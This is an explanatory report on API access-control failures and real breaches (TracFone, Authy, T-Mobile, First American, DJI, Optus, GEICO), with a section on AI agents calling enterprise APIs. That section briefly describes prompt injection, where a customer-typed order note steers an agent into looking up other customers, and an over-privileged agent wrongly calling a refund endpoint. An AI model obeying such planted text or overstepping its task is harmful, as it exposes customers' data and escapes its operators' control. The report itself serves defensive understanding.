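# Lessons from API security failures for exposing AI agents to enterprise systems

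## What is an API, and what changes when an AI agent calls it?

An application programming interface (API) lets one program request data or actions from another. A weather app on a phone, for instance, fetches its forecasts through a weather service's API. Companies run some APIs for customers and business partners and others for internal use, such as letting a billing system read the customer database. No employee checks each request, so the API's own code and settings must enforce the rules about who may have which data. Where those rules were missing or too loose, outsiders have taken customer records in bulk. Companies now connect AI agents to the same APIs. An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by choosing and calling tools in a loop, and many of those tools are programs that call APIs.

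### One request and four checks

An API has endpoints, each of them one address that serves one kind of request. Suppose that an online shop has an API for its orders, and that a customer, Maria, opens the shop's app to find out where her parcel is. The app sends this request to the shop's server:

`GET /orders/1002`

GET means that the app is asking to read something. POST would create a record, PUT or PATCH would change one, and DELETE would remove it. The rest is the address, which gives the endpoint for single orders followed by the order number. The app also sends a credential, a string of characters it received when Maria signed in. The server returns a status code (200 for success, 403 for a refusal) and, if the request succeeded, the data in named fields: the items, the price, the delivery address, and the parcel's status. The app then displays this data on the screen.

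Maria normally sees only the screen, but because the app runs on her own phone, she can use free software to record the requests it sends. She can then write requests by hand that the app would never send. The server therefore has to apply its rules to every request, whatever program sent it. For `GET /orders/1002`, that means four checks.

Authentication means checking who is calling. The server verifies that the credential is genuine, has not expired and belongs to Maria. Without this check, anyone on the internet who finds the address can read orders. A weak check can be almost as bad. OWASP's *The Ten Most Critical API Security Risks* (2019), a guide from a non-profit foundation for software security, gives the example of a password reset that relies on a six-digit code sent by text message. If the API has no rate limit, which caps how many requests a caller may make in a given time,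 a script can try every code and find the right one within minutes.

The other three checks are forms of authorization, which is checking what an identified caller may do or see. A function-level check determines whether Maria may use a given function. Customers may read an order, but they may not issue refunds or export all orders. If the server omits this check, Maria can delete an order by changing GET to DELETE, or get every order with one request by guessing that an address such as `/orders/export_all` exists. OWASP describes an invitation-only app where an attacker changed the request for reading an invitation into one for creating an invitation, and sent himself an invitation with the role of administrator. Such guesses are easier to make with APIs than with web pages because API addresses follow regular patterns.

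The object-level check comes next and tests whether this caller may reach this particular record. Maria is a customer, and customers may read orders, so her request for another customer's order, `GET /orders/1003`, passes both authentication and the function-level check. Only a check that Maria owns order 1003 will stop it. If nobody wrote that check, a short script that counts upward through the order numbers will collect every customer's name, address and purchases. Security practitioners call this flaw broken object level authorization or insecure direct object reference. It can also let an attacker control physical objects. SC Media's *What is the OWASP API Security Top 10?* relays the case of a carmaker whose app controls cars by vehicle identification number without verifying the owner, so anyone who reads the number through the windshield can unlock and start someone else's car.

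According to OWASP, the flaw is so common because the server usually does not fully track what the client is doing and relies on identifiers in the request to decide which record to fetch. OWASP recommends replacing consecutive numbers with long random identifiers, which are harder to guess. These can still leak, so the server also needs the object-level check. In another OWASP example, an attacker gets a list of online shops' names from one endpoint of an API, then puts each name into the address of another endpoint to read the revenue figures of thousands of shops.

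Last, a field-level check determines which parts of the record Maria may receive. The shop's database may store a fraud score and the supplier's price alongside her order. If the server sends the full record and relies on the app to hide those fields, Maria can read them in the recorded traffic. OWASP gives a more serious example in which a security guard's app displays only the cameras in his own buildings, but the server's response lists every camera on the site, each with a token for its live picture. The server also needs to check which fields a user may change. Without that check, a ride-sharing customer editing her profile can add a field for her credit balance to the request, and the server will store whatever amount she enters.

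A request can pass one of these checks and still fail the next. *OWASP API Security Top 10 List 2023 Refresh* (Shkedy, 2023) gives the example of a dating app where a registered user is allowed to call the profile endpoint and open another person's public profile, but the response also exposes that person's full name and exact location. Shkedy also gives a reason why authorization goes wrong more often than authentication. A company can build authentication in one or a few places and give it to a specialist team, but authorization checks belong in hundreds or thousands of places in the code and configuration, and nearly every engineer has to write some of them.

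### Keys, tokens and scopes

An API key is a fixed secret string that identifies the calling program and usually stays valid until someone revokes it. It suits the shop's warehouse software, which calls the orders API all day without acting for any particular person. An API key does not identify a person, and OWASP advises against using keys to authenticate users.

An access token is a credential that lets its holder call an API, often for a limited time and purpose. Its scope is the set of operations it permits, such as reading orders but not changing them. Servers usually accept a token from whoever presents it, so anyone who steals a token can use it.

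OAuth is the standard for letting one program act on a user's account in another without the user sharing a password. If Maria wants a budgeting app to read her purchases from a shop, she approves this on the shop's website, and the app receives an access token with a scope such as "may read orders". That scope specifies which function the app may use but not which orders it may read, so the server still has to check that order 1002 belongs to Maria.

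### What the OWASP list ranks

The 2019 guide was the first edition of the OWASP API Security Top 10, the source of most of the field's vocabulary. A group of security experts first collected about a year's worth of public reports from vulnerability databases and bug bounty platforms, where companies pay outsiders for finding flaws, but OWASP made no public call for data. Practitioners experienced in penetration testing (attacking systems with the owner's permission) then wrote their own top ten lists. OWASP drafted the guide as a consensus between the statistics from the reports and these personal lists, and a second group of practitioners reviewed the draft.

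*Call for Data* (Shkedy, 2022) asked vendors and other organisations to contribute data for the 2023 edition of the OWASP API Security Top 10. According to *What's missing from the OWASP API Security Top 10 2023* (Invicti, 2023), a commentary from a security vendor, too few responded to support useful statistics, so the team relied instead on published incident reports and discussions with experts. *OWASP API Security Top 10 2023 Release Candidate* (Silva, 2023) opened a draft to public comment in February, and the final version followed in June.

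Each risk has scores from 1 to 3 for how easily an attacker can exploit it, how widespread it is, how easily someone can detect it, and how severe its technical impact is. According to Wallarm, another vendor, the overall score is the average of the first three multiplied by the impact, which gives a result between 1 and 9. The ranking evidently reflects judgement as well as these scores. On the 2019 scores, broken object level authorization ranks first with an 8, while injection, in which an attacker slips commands into the data that a server processes, has the same score but ranks eighth. In 2023 security misconfiguration reached the maximum of 9, yet it moved down from seventh place to eighth.

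OWASP notes that the scores don't account for how likely an attack is or how much it would harm a particular business. The prevalence score rates how common a weakness is, but it isn't based on a count of breaches. Miessler, a security practitioner, says that OWASP's lists in general are made by a small group of capable volunteers doing their best with uneven data, and that they tend to be helpful as long as nobody mistakes them for science. That seems right for this list, which is good evidence of what experienced testers worry about but poor evidence of how often each failure leads to a breach. Its categories correspond to the four checks and two related problems, as follows.

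| Problem | 2019 edition | 2023 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication | 2. Broken User Authentication | 2. Broken Authentication |
| Function-level check | 5. Broken Function Level Authorization | 5. Broken Function Level Authorization |
| Object-level check | 1. Broken Object Level Authorization | 1. Broken Object Level Authorization |
| Field-level check | 3. Excessive Data Exposure; 6. Mass Assignment | 3. Broken Object Property Level Authorization |
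| Limits on use | 4. Lack of Resources & Rate Limiting | 4. Unrestricted Resource Consumption |
| Keeping track of APIs | 9. Improper Assets Management | 9. Improper Inventory Management |

### An agent at work

Tom, who works on the shop's support team, asks an agent to find out why order 1002 is late and to draft a reply to the customer. The program that runs the agent sends the model this task and a list of tools, each with a name, a description in ordinary language and the inputs it takes. The model outputs the name of a tool, say `get_order`, with 1002 as the input. The model has no network connection of its own, so the program reads the output and runs the tool, which attaches a credential and sends `GET /orders/1002`. The program adds the response to the text the model is working from, and the model chooses again, perhaps picking a tool that looks up the parcel by the order's tracking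 number. The loop ends when the model writes its answer instead of choosing another tool, or when the program reaches its step limit.

This involves three identities: the user (Tom), the agent, and the service, here the shop's order system. When Maria used the app, she was the only caller the server needed to identify. Now there are two, Tom and the agent, and the credential may identify either. Suppose Tom may see only his own region's orders, but the agent's tools use a single API key for the whole department. The server can check what the key allows, but nothing in the request identifies Tom, so his regional limit won't apply unless the tool enforces it.

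Without a common standard, developers would have to write a separate connection for each pairing of an agent and a service. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, is an open standard for how agents find and call tools. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang et al., 2026) describes MCP's three parts. The host is the AI application that the user sees, the client is a component inside the host that manages the connections, and the MCP server is the program that offers the tools. The protocol specifies how a client requests the list of tools, how it calls one, and the format of the messages. An MCP server can run on the user's own device or remotely. A remote server needs the same protections as any other web service.

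The first version of MCP did not require authentication for remote servers. A revision in March 2025 made OAuth the framework for connections over the web. Many MCP servers also connect to other systems. Of the 119 OAuth-based servers that Zhou and colleagues could test fully, 81 used delegated access to reach another platform or service. MCP standardizes how to connect, but someone still has to write the check that decides whether Tom may see order 1002, either in the MCP server or in the API behind it.

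The larger difference from ordinary software is how the sequence of calls is decided. A developer fixed the shop app's calls in advance, so a reviewer can read the code and list every endpoint the app will use. An agent chooses its calls at run time, based on the task, the tool descriptions and earlier responses, so two runs of the same task may differ. The available tools and the credential's permissions limit which calls the agent can make, but no one has specified in advance which of those calls it will make.

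Text that the agent reads can also affect what it does. Order 1002 may include a delivery note that a customer typed. The app only displays the note, but the agent's model uses it as part of the input for choosing the next step. If the note is phrased as an instruction to look up other customers, the model may follow it, which is known as prompt injection. A missing field-level check also matters more with an agent. The app hid the fraud score from anyone who looked only at the screen, but a model generally receives everything the tool returns. Unless the tool removes the score from the response, it can end up in the reply to the customer.

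The four checks are still just as necessary, and they work the same way. Attackers have always composed their own requests, and an object-level check that stops a hostile script will stop an agent that makes the same call. But agents are a new kind of legitimate caller, because they have valid credentials and yet their own developers cannot predict their next request.

### Missing checks, over-permissive access and forgotten APIs

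Three kinds of API failure matter for agents. One is a missing check, where the server lacks one of the four checks or applies it on only some endpoints. For example, Maria receives order 1003 because no code checked whether the order was hers.

Over-permissive access is access wider than the caller's task needs. The API has checks in place, and the request passes them. If Tom's agent only drafts replies but holds a token that also permits refunds, a mistaken call to the refund endpoint succeeds and looks like any other refund in the server's records. The principle of least privilege is to give each caller only the access its task needs. Neither edition of the OWASP list has a separate category for this failure, perhaps because the fault lies in the access someone granted, and the API's code may be sound.

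A forgotten API is one that is still reachable although nobody uses, owns or maintains it. The shop may have moved its app to `/v2/orders/1002`, with all four checks, and left `/v1/orders/1002` running on the same database with none. OWASP describes an attacker who replaced "v2" with "v1" in the address of a local search service's API and reached the personal data of more than 100 million users. The old version lacked a check, and the company could have closed the leak by adding it or by switching that version off. Either repair requires someone to know that the old version is still running, so the usual precaution is an API inventory, a maintained list of an organisation's APIs with their owners, versions and purposes.

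## How did APIs with missing checks leak data?

Attackers got customer information from TracFone, a US prepaid mobile phone company, in three breaches between January 2021 and January 2023, each time through weaknesses related to its customer-facing APIs. Companies seldom explain publicly how a breach happened, but TracFone had to answer questions from the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone companies. *In the Matter of TracFone Wireless, Inc* (2024) is the consent decree (a settlement with the force of an order) that ended the FCC's investigation. In it, TracFone admits, for the purposes of FCC enforcement, that the description of the three incidents is true. The public version gives few technical details and redacts the number of customers, but it is still stronger evidence than a security vendor's account.

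### TracFone's three incidents

The first incident may have begun in January 2021. Attackers exploited weaknesses in authentication and in a few APIs to read customer account data, including names, billing addresses, subscribed features and the number of lines. They then had some customers' phone numbers transferred to other carriers. Carriers ordinarily offer this transfer, called a port-out, so that customers can keep their number when they switch. A thief who ports someone else's number receives that person's calls and text messages, including any sign-in codes from a bank.

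TracFone discovered the breach in December 2021, when its monitoring flagged an unusually high number of port-out requests and customers complained about transfers they had not requested. The attackers had begun reading the data up to eleven months earlier, but TracFone noticed only when they used it to transfer customers' phone numbers. It would not have caught attackers this way if they had only copied and sold the records. In January 2022 TracFone began notifying customers of port-out requests and requiring a randomly generated PIN for transfers to other companies' brands. It then spent several months investigating and securing the systems involved.

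TracFone reported two more incidents, on 20 December 2022 and 13 January 2023. Both involved its order websites, where one vulnerability let attackers read order information without proper authentication. When TracFone blocked the attackers' first method, they switched to a second that exploited the same vulnerability. TracFone had a long-term fix in place by February 2023. The FCC does not describe the two methods, but the online shop from the previous section illustrates how this could happen. If the shop blocks the internet addresses a stranger is using, the stranger can send requests from other addresses, and the server will keep returning orders until someone adds the missing check.

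The decree also requires TracFone to stop giving new orders predictable numbers, which suggests that the attackers could try order numbers in sequence. An object-level check alone could not have helped, because it compares a record's owner with the caller, and the server had not properly established the caller's identity.

Many of the exposed accounts were inactive, so the attackers could still reach former customers' data. TracFone agreed to pay $16 million to settle with the FCC. According to CyberScoop's *FCC, Tracfone Wireless reach $16M cyber and privacy settlement*, this was the first FCC settlement with specific conditions on API security.

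### An endpoint that asked for no credential

Authy is an app from the communications company Twilio that gives people a second proof of identity when they sign in to other services. One endpoint of its API let anyone check, without authentication, whether a phone number was registered with Authy. According to NIST's *CVE-2024-39891* (2024), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, attackers exploited this in June 2024 by sending the endpoint a stream of phone numbers. An attacker who collects millions of these answers can compile a list of Authy customers, even though each answer reveals very little.

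A hacking group called ShinyHunters posted such a list in late June. SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that it allegedly held 33 million phone numbers, and ITPro's *Twilio warns Authy users of imminent social engineering attacks* adds that it was said to include account IDs, account status and the number of devices. Twilio's *Security Alert* (2024), published on 1 July, about a week after the post, confirmed the unauthenticated endpoint and the exposure of phone numbers. It gave no total, so the 33 million figure comes only from the attackers. Twilio found no evidence that they had entered its systems, and the Authy accounts were safe. The company warned users about fraudulent messages, since a fake security alert is more convincing when the sender knows which security app the victim uses.

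Twilio closed the leak by refusing unauthenticated requests. This lets Twilio identify the caller, but someone with a genuine account could still test millions of phone numbers unless the endpoint also has a rate limit.

### T-Mobile's permission settings

In a breach of about the same size, an attacker obtained data on about 37 million current T-Mobile customer accounts, a number the company confirmed. The data included names, billing addresses, email addresses, phone numbers and dates of birth, though many of the records were incomplete. The FCC's decree, *In the Matter of T-Mobile US, Inc* (2024), attributes the breach to human error in the permission settings of an API, which allowed the attacker to submit queries and receive account data. The failure may have been in authentication, in the function-level check or in both, because the word "permission" suggests authorization but the decree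 does not state whether the attacker had to present a credential.

An attacker first retrieved T-Mobile customer data around 25 November 2022, according to the company's filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), quoted in The Record's *T-Mobile confirms another data breach affecting 37 million customer accounts*. T-Mobile noticed on 5 January 2023 and stopped the activity within a day. Over those six weeks, the attacker collected data from an average of about 900,000 accounts a day through a single API.

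The same decree covers three other T-Mobile breaches, which all took more work than the API breach, where the attacker only had to send queries. In 2021 an attacker impersonated a legitimate connection to telecommunications equipment, guessed server passwords and moved between parts of the network, after what appears to have been months of reconnaissance. In the other two, the attackers relied at least partly on tricking employees into giving up their credentials. T-Mobile settled but disputes that its security fell below any standard that applied at the time.

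### First American's numbered documents

First American, the second-largest title insurer in the United States, insures home buyers and lenders against defects in the ownership of a property. To do this, it collects bank statements, tax records and Social Security numbers. Employees and title agents shared these documents through a web application called EaglePro, which emailed the recipient a link. EaglePro was not strictly an API, but its server also had to decide whether to allow each request.

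The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Statement of Charges and Notice of Hearing* (2020) alleges that, after a software update in 2014, each link to a First American document contained the document's number. Because First American numbered its documents consecutively, anyone with a link could change the number and open a different document, whoever it belonged to. The links needed no login and never expired, and by May 2019 the system storing the documents held more than 850 million of them. These were allegations, but the regulator repeated the central one, that a person with a link could open documents from unrelated transactions, when it announced a settlement in 2023 (reprinted in Dissent, 2023, *DFS Announces $1 Million Cybersecurity Settlement With First American Title Insurance Company*).

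The server had neither authentication nor an object-level check. A login would have kept out strangers, but a signed-in home buyer could still have changed the number and read another family's tax records. To prevent that, the server also needed to check that someone had shared the requested document with that buyer.

First American's own security testers found the fault in December 2018. They warned in their January 2019 report that Google had already indexed more than 5,000 of the exposed documents. The testers opened ten documents, saw nothing sensitive in them, and rated the fault as medium severity. They also urged the application team to look further, but it did not. According to the company's own figures from April 2018, staff had tagged 65 million of the 753 million documents then in the store as sensitive, and 30% of a random sample of the untagged ones were sensitive too, which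 puts the sensitive share of the store at roughly 36%. At that rate, ten documents drawn at random would all be harmless only about once in ninety tries, so the testers' ten were probably not typical.

The director of the testing team then mistakenly entered the fault in the tracking system as low severity, which allowed 90 days for a repair. The job went to a new employee with little experience in data security, who never received the testers' report. The 90 days passed, and the fault was still there on 24 May 2019, when the journalist Brian Krebs published an article about it. According to the SEC (2021), the senior executives who handled the company's public response did not know that their own staff had found the problem months earlier.

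How much data outsiders took is uncertain. ALTA's *First American Completes Investigation Into Information Security Incident* (2019), a notice from the title insurers' trade association, gives the company's count of 32 consumers whose private information someone had probably accessed. The regulator cites the company's analysis as also finding that automated programs fetched more than 350,000 documents without authorization in eleven months. The figures are compatible because one counts people and the other counts documents, many of which may have held nothing private. But the links had been open since at least October 2014, and the company had web logs only from June 2018 onward, so there is no way to tell what was taken during more than three and a half years of the exposure.

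### One owner's token and 7,000 vacuum cleaners

The same fault appeared in a new product in 2026. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums* that Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer, wanted to steer his DJI Romo robot vacuum with a PlayStation controller. He used an AI coding assistant to work out how the vacuum communicated with DJI's servers and extracted the token that proved he owned it. The servers accepted that token for nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries. Azdoufal could have watched live video from strangers' homes, switched on microphones and drawn up floor plans, but he reported the fault to journalists.

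The servers didn't check whether each vacuum was his. His token was genuine, so authentication worked. A function-level check would also have let him through, because owners are entitled to use the cameras on their vacuums.

DJI's *Security and Continuous Improvement* calls this a "backend validation issue" and says the company found it during a routine internal review in late January, before two independent researchers reported it. The fault also affected some of DJI's power stations. DJI says it has fixed the fault and found no evidence of misuse. DroneDJ's *DJI fixes ROMO security bug that exposed thousands of homes* notes that this timeline differs slightly from the researcher's account, and that Azdoufal shared an email in which DJI promised him $30,000 for one of his discoveries. DJI's statement does not say when the fault first appeared, but it lists three security certifications for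 the Romo. If the product already held them in January, none of the assessments had caught the problem.

### How long the faults lasted

When a check is missing, the server returns the same success code for an improper request as for a proper one, and nothing appears in the error log. The leak is discovered only when someone notices an unusual volume of traffic, a consequence such as the port-outs, or the missing check itself.

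| Case | Check that failed | Extent | Duration | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TracFone accounts | Authentication | Not public | About a year, from January 2021 | TracFone, through port-outs and complaints |
| TracFone orders | Authentication | Not public | Start not public; fixed by February 2023 | TracFone |
| Authy | Authentication | 33 million phone numbers, according to the attackers | Start not public; exploited in June 2024 | Twilio, but the attackers went public first |
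| T-Mobile | Probably authorization | About 37 million accounts | Six weeks | T-Mobile |
| First American | Object-level check and authentication | Over 850 million documents exposed | At least October 2014 to May 2019 | Its own testers, then outsiders |
| DJI | Object-level check | Nearly 7,000 vacuums | Start not public; found in January 2026 | DJI, by its own account, and outside researchers |

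### Why object-level checks go missing

Authorization checks belong in many places in the code, as Shkedy noted, and object-level checks are especially hard to centralize. A function-level check can often use a single table of roles and permitted actions, but an object-level check depends on whose record it is, which usually has to be looked up in the database. The rule also varies by type of record. In the online shop, an order belongs to the customer who placed it, but an invoice may belong to a firm with several buyers, and a courier may need a delivery address only until the parcel arrives. Developers have to write the right rule for each endpoint, and the endpoint for orders may have a check while the one for the matching invoices, written a year later by someone else, has none.

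The omission is also hard to see, because the code works without it. Here are two ways for the shop's server to look up Maria's order:

```
find the order where number = 1002
find the order where number = 1002 and customer = Maria
```

Only the second contains an object-level check, but both return the same result when Maria asks for her own order. A developer who tests the endpoint will normally sign in as a test customer, request one of that customer's orders and confirm that it arrives. Both versions pass that test. To tell them apart, the developer has to sign in as one customer, request another customer's order and confirm that it is refused. That requires two accounts with data in them, and a developer who thinks to test what should fail. If the shop has four kinds of user and 300 endpoints that handle individual records, it needs at least 1,200 such tests.

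Testers who click through the app won't find the gap either, since the app only requests the user's own orders. Azdoufal came across DJI's fault because he had written his own program to connect to its servers. The response containing order 1003 is well formed, so an automated scanning tool can't recognize it as a leak unless someone has specified which orders belong to which test account.

This explanation follows from how the checks work and fits the cases, but it doesn't show how often developers leave the check out. Okta, which sells access management software, says that most APIs by default let a valid credential reach any record, but it offers no survey to support this. At First American, an update to an application already in use introduced the fault, so a company that tests only at launch whether its API refuses unauthorized requests can still lose that protection in a later release.

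## Why do forgotten APIs stay open?

A software change at Optus, an Australian phone and internet company, weakened a security check. About four years later, in September 2022, an attacker used the gap to copy the records of about 9.5 million people. By then Optus had found and fixed the mistake on its main website, but it remained at a second, unused address for the same API.

Most of the detail comes from the Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA), the telecommunications regulator, which is suing Optus and whose statement of claim became public, partly redacted, in June 2024. Optus has confirmed some of it. In a statement quoted in *Optus breach allegedly enabled by access control coding error* (Crozier, 2024), the company's interim chief executive said that the attacker had exploited a vulnerability arising from "a historical coding error". He also said that Optus would defend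 the case, so the dates of the error and the missed chances to find it are ACMA's allegations. The privacy regulator has brought a separate case, which *ACMA takes Optus Mobile to court over 2025 Triple Zero outage* (Pollock, 2026) mentioned in July 2026 without reporting an outcome.

### Optus, 2018 to 2022

Optus built the API so that customers could see their own account information on its website. According to Croft (2024), in *ACMA says coding error to blame for Optus cyber attack*, ACMA dates its two addresses to April 2017. One was the main website, and the other was a subdomain, a separate address under the same company name. ACMA alleges this sequence:

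| Date | Main website | Subdomain |
|---|---|---|
| September 2018 | A code change weakens the access control | The same change has the same effect |
| June 2020 | Still has the error | Becomes reachable from the internet, with the error |
| August 2021 | Optus finds the error and fixes it | The error stays |
| 17–20 September 2022 | Already fixed | An attacker copies customer data |
| 21 September 2022 | Already fixed | Optus takes the endpoint offline |

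ACMA counts at least three chances for Optus to notice the error on the subdomain, which CPO Magazine's *Australian Authorities Trace Optus Data Breach to Access Control Coding Error* dates to September 2018, June 2020 and August 2021. The first came when Optus reviewed and tested the new code before releasing it. A test to confirm that the API refused requests without valid credentials should have exposed the problem. The second came when Optus made the subdomain reachable from the internet, which was a reason to check what outsiders could request from it. The third, thirteen months before the attack, looks the easiest because Optus knew exactly what the mistake was and only had to look for it elsewhere.

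Optus could also have prevented the theft without finding the error, by switching off the subdomain. Abbott (2024), in *Optus and Medibank Data Breach Cases Allege Cyber Security Failures*, quotes ACMA's complaint that it sat "dormant and vulnerable to attack for two years" although nobody needed it. Clark (2024), in *Optus domain unsecured for four years led to data breach*, reports that the domain had been dormant since 2017. Both accounts can be true if the subdomain was already dormant when it went on the internet in 2020. Through it, the attacker obtained names, dates of birth, phone numbers and email addresses of current and former customers. Clark adds that the theft included passport or driver's licence details for 2.5 million people.

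When the Optus breach became public, people usually explained it by saying that the API had no authentication. ACMA says Optus had put access controls in place and then accidentally weakened one. The result for the attacker was much the same. CPO Magazine describes someone working through numbers in the web address and receiving customer information without authenticating, as anyone with a link could do at First American. But the difference matters to a company looking for such faults, because a 2017 record of which APIs had access controls would have listed this one as protected, and that entry would have been wrong from September 2018 onward.

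ACMA and Optus disagree about how skilled the attacker was. ACMA calls the method "a simple process of trial and error" that needed no inside knowledge. Optus describes a determined criminal who imitated normal customer activity and rotated through tens of thousands of IP addresses. Both accounts can be true if getting the data was easy but staying unnoticed took more effort. The attacker copied 9.5 million records in about three days, or roughly three million a day, more than three times the rate in the T-Mobile breach. But if the records were spread evenly over 20,000 IP addresses, each address would account for fewer than 500, so limiting requests per IP address would have been a weak defence.

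Yet imitating customers should not have worked on this subdomain. If it was dormant, it normally had almost no traffic, so even a few hundred ordinary-looking requests would have been unusual. To recognize that, someone at Optus would have had to know that the subdomain was still running and that customers no longer used it.

### GEICO's two quoting tools

The US car insurer GEICO had a similar problem with two tools that were both in use. Most public information about it comes from November 2024 settlements with New York's Attorney General and Department of Financial Services (DFS), so it reflects the findings of regulators, not a court.

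When a visitor to GEICO's website entered a name or address to get an insurance quote, the quote tool filled in other information that GEICO bought from data brokers, including the person's driver's licence number. According to DataGuidance's *AG and NYDFS secure $11.3M from two insurance companies over data breaches*, the Attorney General found that GEICO should have designed the tool to transmit only masked licence numbers, which means the tool lacked a field-level check.

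The Record's *New York fines Geico, Travelers $11 million for exposed driver's license numbers* describes how attackers began using the tool in November 2020 to look up other people's licence numbers. More than a month later, GEICO noticed a jump in applications that the tool had pre-filled but nobody had completed. By January 2021 the company had introduced a measure to mask the numbers, and its security team was searching criminal forums, where it found people discussing how to get them out of GEICO's systems. The attackers used some of the numbers to claim unemployment benefits in the victims' names.

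After GEICO repaired the website, the attackers turned to the quoting tool for insurance agents, which ran on a separate platform. The Attorney General found that when GEICO put the consumer tool on the internet, it left the insurance agents' APIs accessible in that tool's code. A browser downloads a website's code to run it, so outsiders could probably discover these APIs by reading it.

GEICO saw unusual activity on its API endpoints but did not recognize it as theft until 1 March 2021, when it heard from the criminals. TechTarget's *New York fines Geico, Travelers $11.3M over data breaches* quotes the DFS order, which says GEICO received a message offering to sell the data back. Someone who had fallen out with the attackers also wrote to GEICO, explaining the steps in the attack and how to fix the vulnerability.

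The attackers took 135,414 licence numbers, about 116,600 of them belonging to New Yorkers. Insurance Journal's *New York Fines GEICO $9.75M, Travelers $1.5M Over Auto Insurance Cyber Breaches* reports that the vast majority of the New Yorkers' data came from the agents' tool. A law firm's summary, *Insurance Companies Face $11.3 Million in Fines Due to Cybersecurity Failures* (Copeland, 2024), attributes most of it to GEICO's "online quoting tool", which could mean either tool. If Insurance Journal is right, the attackers took most of the New Yorkers' data through the tool that GEICO had not yet repaired.

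DFS had warned insurers in January 2021 that criminals were stealing data through online quoting tools. According to Copeland, DFS told companies to review the security of their customer-facing websites immediately. That was sensible advice about the attacks known at the time, but a company that followed it literally would not have reviewed its tool for agents. Another insurer, Travelers, received several such alerts between January and April 2021. In April, attackers used stolen passwords to enter its portal for independent agents, and Travelers did not notice for more than seven months. The fault was different because the Travelers portal required a password, though not a second proof of identity. But at both companies the attackers used a tool meant for agents, while the warnings concerned quotes for the public.

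### Why the repair stopped at one address

Optus and GEICO each understood a fault in one place but left a related one unfixed elsewhere. Only Optus's subdomain was strictly a forgotten API. GEICO's insurance agents were still using their tool, but GEICO had overlooked that other people could reach it. A search for unused APIs would therefore have found Optus's subdomain but missed GEICO's tool.

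Forgotten APIs stay open partly because companies usually fix only the fault that was reported. Suppose someone tells the online shop that `/v2/orders/1003` opens for the wrong customer. A developer confirms the fault, adds the missing check and tries the address again. The server now refuses the request, so the developer closes the report. Each step was correct, but nobody was asked to check whether `/v1/orders/1003` or the address for invoices had the same fault. That takes a separate search, and the developer may not have access to the other code or know that it exists.

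The location of the check also matters. Optus fixed the error on the main website while it remained on the subdomain, which suggests that the access control worked separately for each address. With a single check inside the API, one repair would have covered both. One mistake in that check would also open every address at once, but it would be easier to find because it would affect the address that customers and testers use every day.

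GEICO's two tools ran on separate platforms, so a single change might not have protected both. After the first attack, the company needed to check where else its systems would disclose licence numbers to unauthorized people. DFS faulted GEICO for never doing that comprehensive review, despite the warnings and the earlier incidents.

### How an API comes to be forgotten

A company usually has a good reason to keep an unused API running for a while, but then the people who knew the reason move on, and the API stays open without anyone deciding that it should.

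The shop's developers finish version 2 of the orders API but cannot switch off version 1 yet, because some customers still use the old app, which calls it. They agree to leave version 1 running for a few months. Around the same time, a colleague sets up a test server with a copy of the real orders, because made-up orders did not reproduce a fault. An outside agency creates a subdomain for a Christmas promotion and connects it to the customer database.

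While these projects last, someone knows what each system is for. Then the developers join another team, the colleague leaves and the agency's contract ends. If the shop never recorded an owner, or named a project that no longer exists as the owner, nobody is responsible for deciding when to switch the system off.

From then on, leaving the API running is easier for everyone than switching it off. Hosting it may cost very little, especially on a server that the shop needs anyway. The warehouse or a business partner might still depend on it, and whoever switched it off would have to answer for the disruption. To rule out a disruption, an employee would have to go through the records of past requests and contact whoever sent them. Leaving the API on disrupts nobody's work, and if it has no users, the company won't receive the complaints that bring many faults to its attention.

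A forgotten API becomes more dangerous even if nobody changes it. When developers find a fault in version 2, they repair version 2 but not the forgotten version 1. If version 1 reads the same database, it can expose the data of customers who joined years after the company stopped using it. A change elsewhere in the network can also put an API on the internet that only employees could reach before. Its developers may have accepted weak checks because outsiders couldn't reach it.

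The public record on Optus and GEICO supports only parts of this general account. At Optus, ACMA alleges the dormancy, the later exposure to the internet and the repair that missed the subdomain. The evidence for a missing owner is weaker. OAIC's *Australian Information Commissioner takes civil penalty action against Optus*, a statement Australia's privacy regulator made after investigating the breach, begins its advice to other organisations with "clear ownership and responsibility over internet-facing domains". In it, the Privacy Commissioner also mentions the risks of using third-party providers. Both remarks fit the account above, but the regulator does not allege that the subdomain had no owner.

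### Counting forgotten APIs

Two cases can't show how common the problem is, and good figures are scarce. Most of the published numbers come from companies that sell tools for finding undocumented APIs, and these companies benefit when the numbers are large.

The number of forgotten APIs found depends at least as much on the method of counting as on the interests of whoever counts. Recording the requests on a company's network and comparing the addresses with its documentation finds undocumented APIs that are in use. It misses a dormant one until somebody calls it, and at Optus that caller may have been the attacker. Searching the internet for addresses under the company's name can find an idle subdomain, but it doesn't show whether an employee is responsible for it, and it misses systems that are reachable only from inside the company. Reading the company's code and server settings reveals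 more, if the person counting knows where all of them are.

Counts of undocumented APIs also depend on what is counted as one. If a tool treats `/orders/1002` and `/orders/1003` as two endpoints, a shop with a million orders appears to have a million endpoints. An undocumented API may also be new and in daily use, which is a different problem from a forgotten one. A percentage of "undocumented APIs" therefore means little unless the publisher explains whose systems it examined, how it found the APIs and what it counted as one. Even then, a vendor's customers are companies that chose to buy a security product, so their results may not hold for others.

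## What happens when a valid token allows too much?

An attacker who steals an access token can take whatever data the token allows, even when no check is missing and no API has been forgotten. The server confirms that the token is genuine and that its scope covers the request, then returns the data. Someone may have granted that access years earlier, for a purpose that needed much less.

### How access builds up

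Suppose the online shop buys a chat assistant for its website. The supplier has already registered its program with the company that hosts the shop's customer database, and has received an identifier and a secret. Priya, who administers the database, clicks "connect". The host shows her a page listing the access the supplier wants, and she approves it. The host then sends the supplier a short-lived code, which the supplier submits with its secret to get an access token.

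The supplier usually also receives a refresh token, which lets it get new access tokens without asking Priya again. Even if each access token expires after an hour, the connection can last for months or years until someone revokes it, and may continue after Priya has left the shop.

A token's scope is often wider than the task requires. The assistant may only need to look up the visitor it is chatting with, but the host may offer a single scope for reading and changing every customer record. Even where narrower scopes exist, the supplier has a reason to request broader ones, because features it adds later will work without another approval page.

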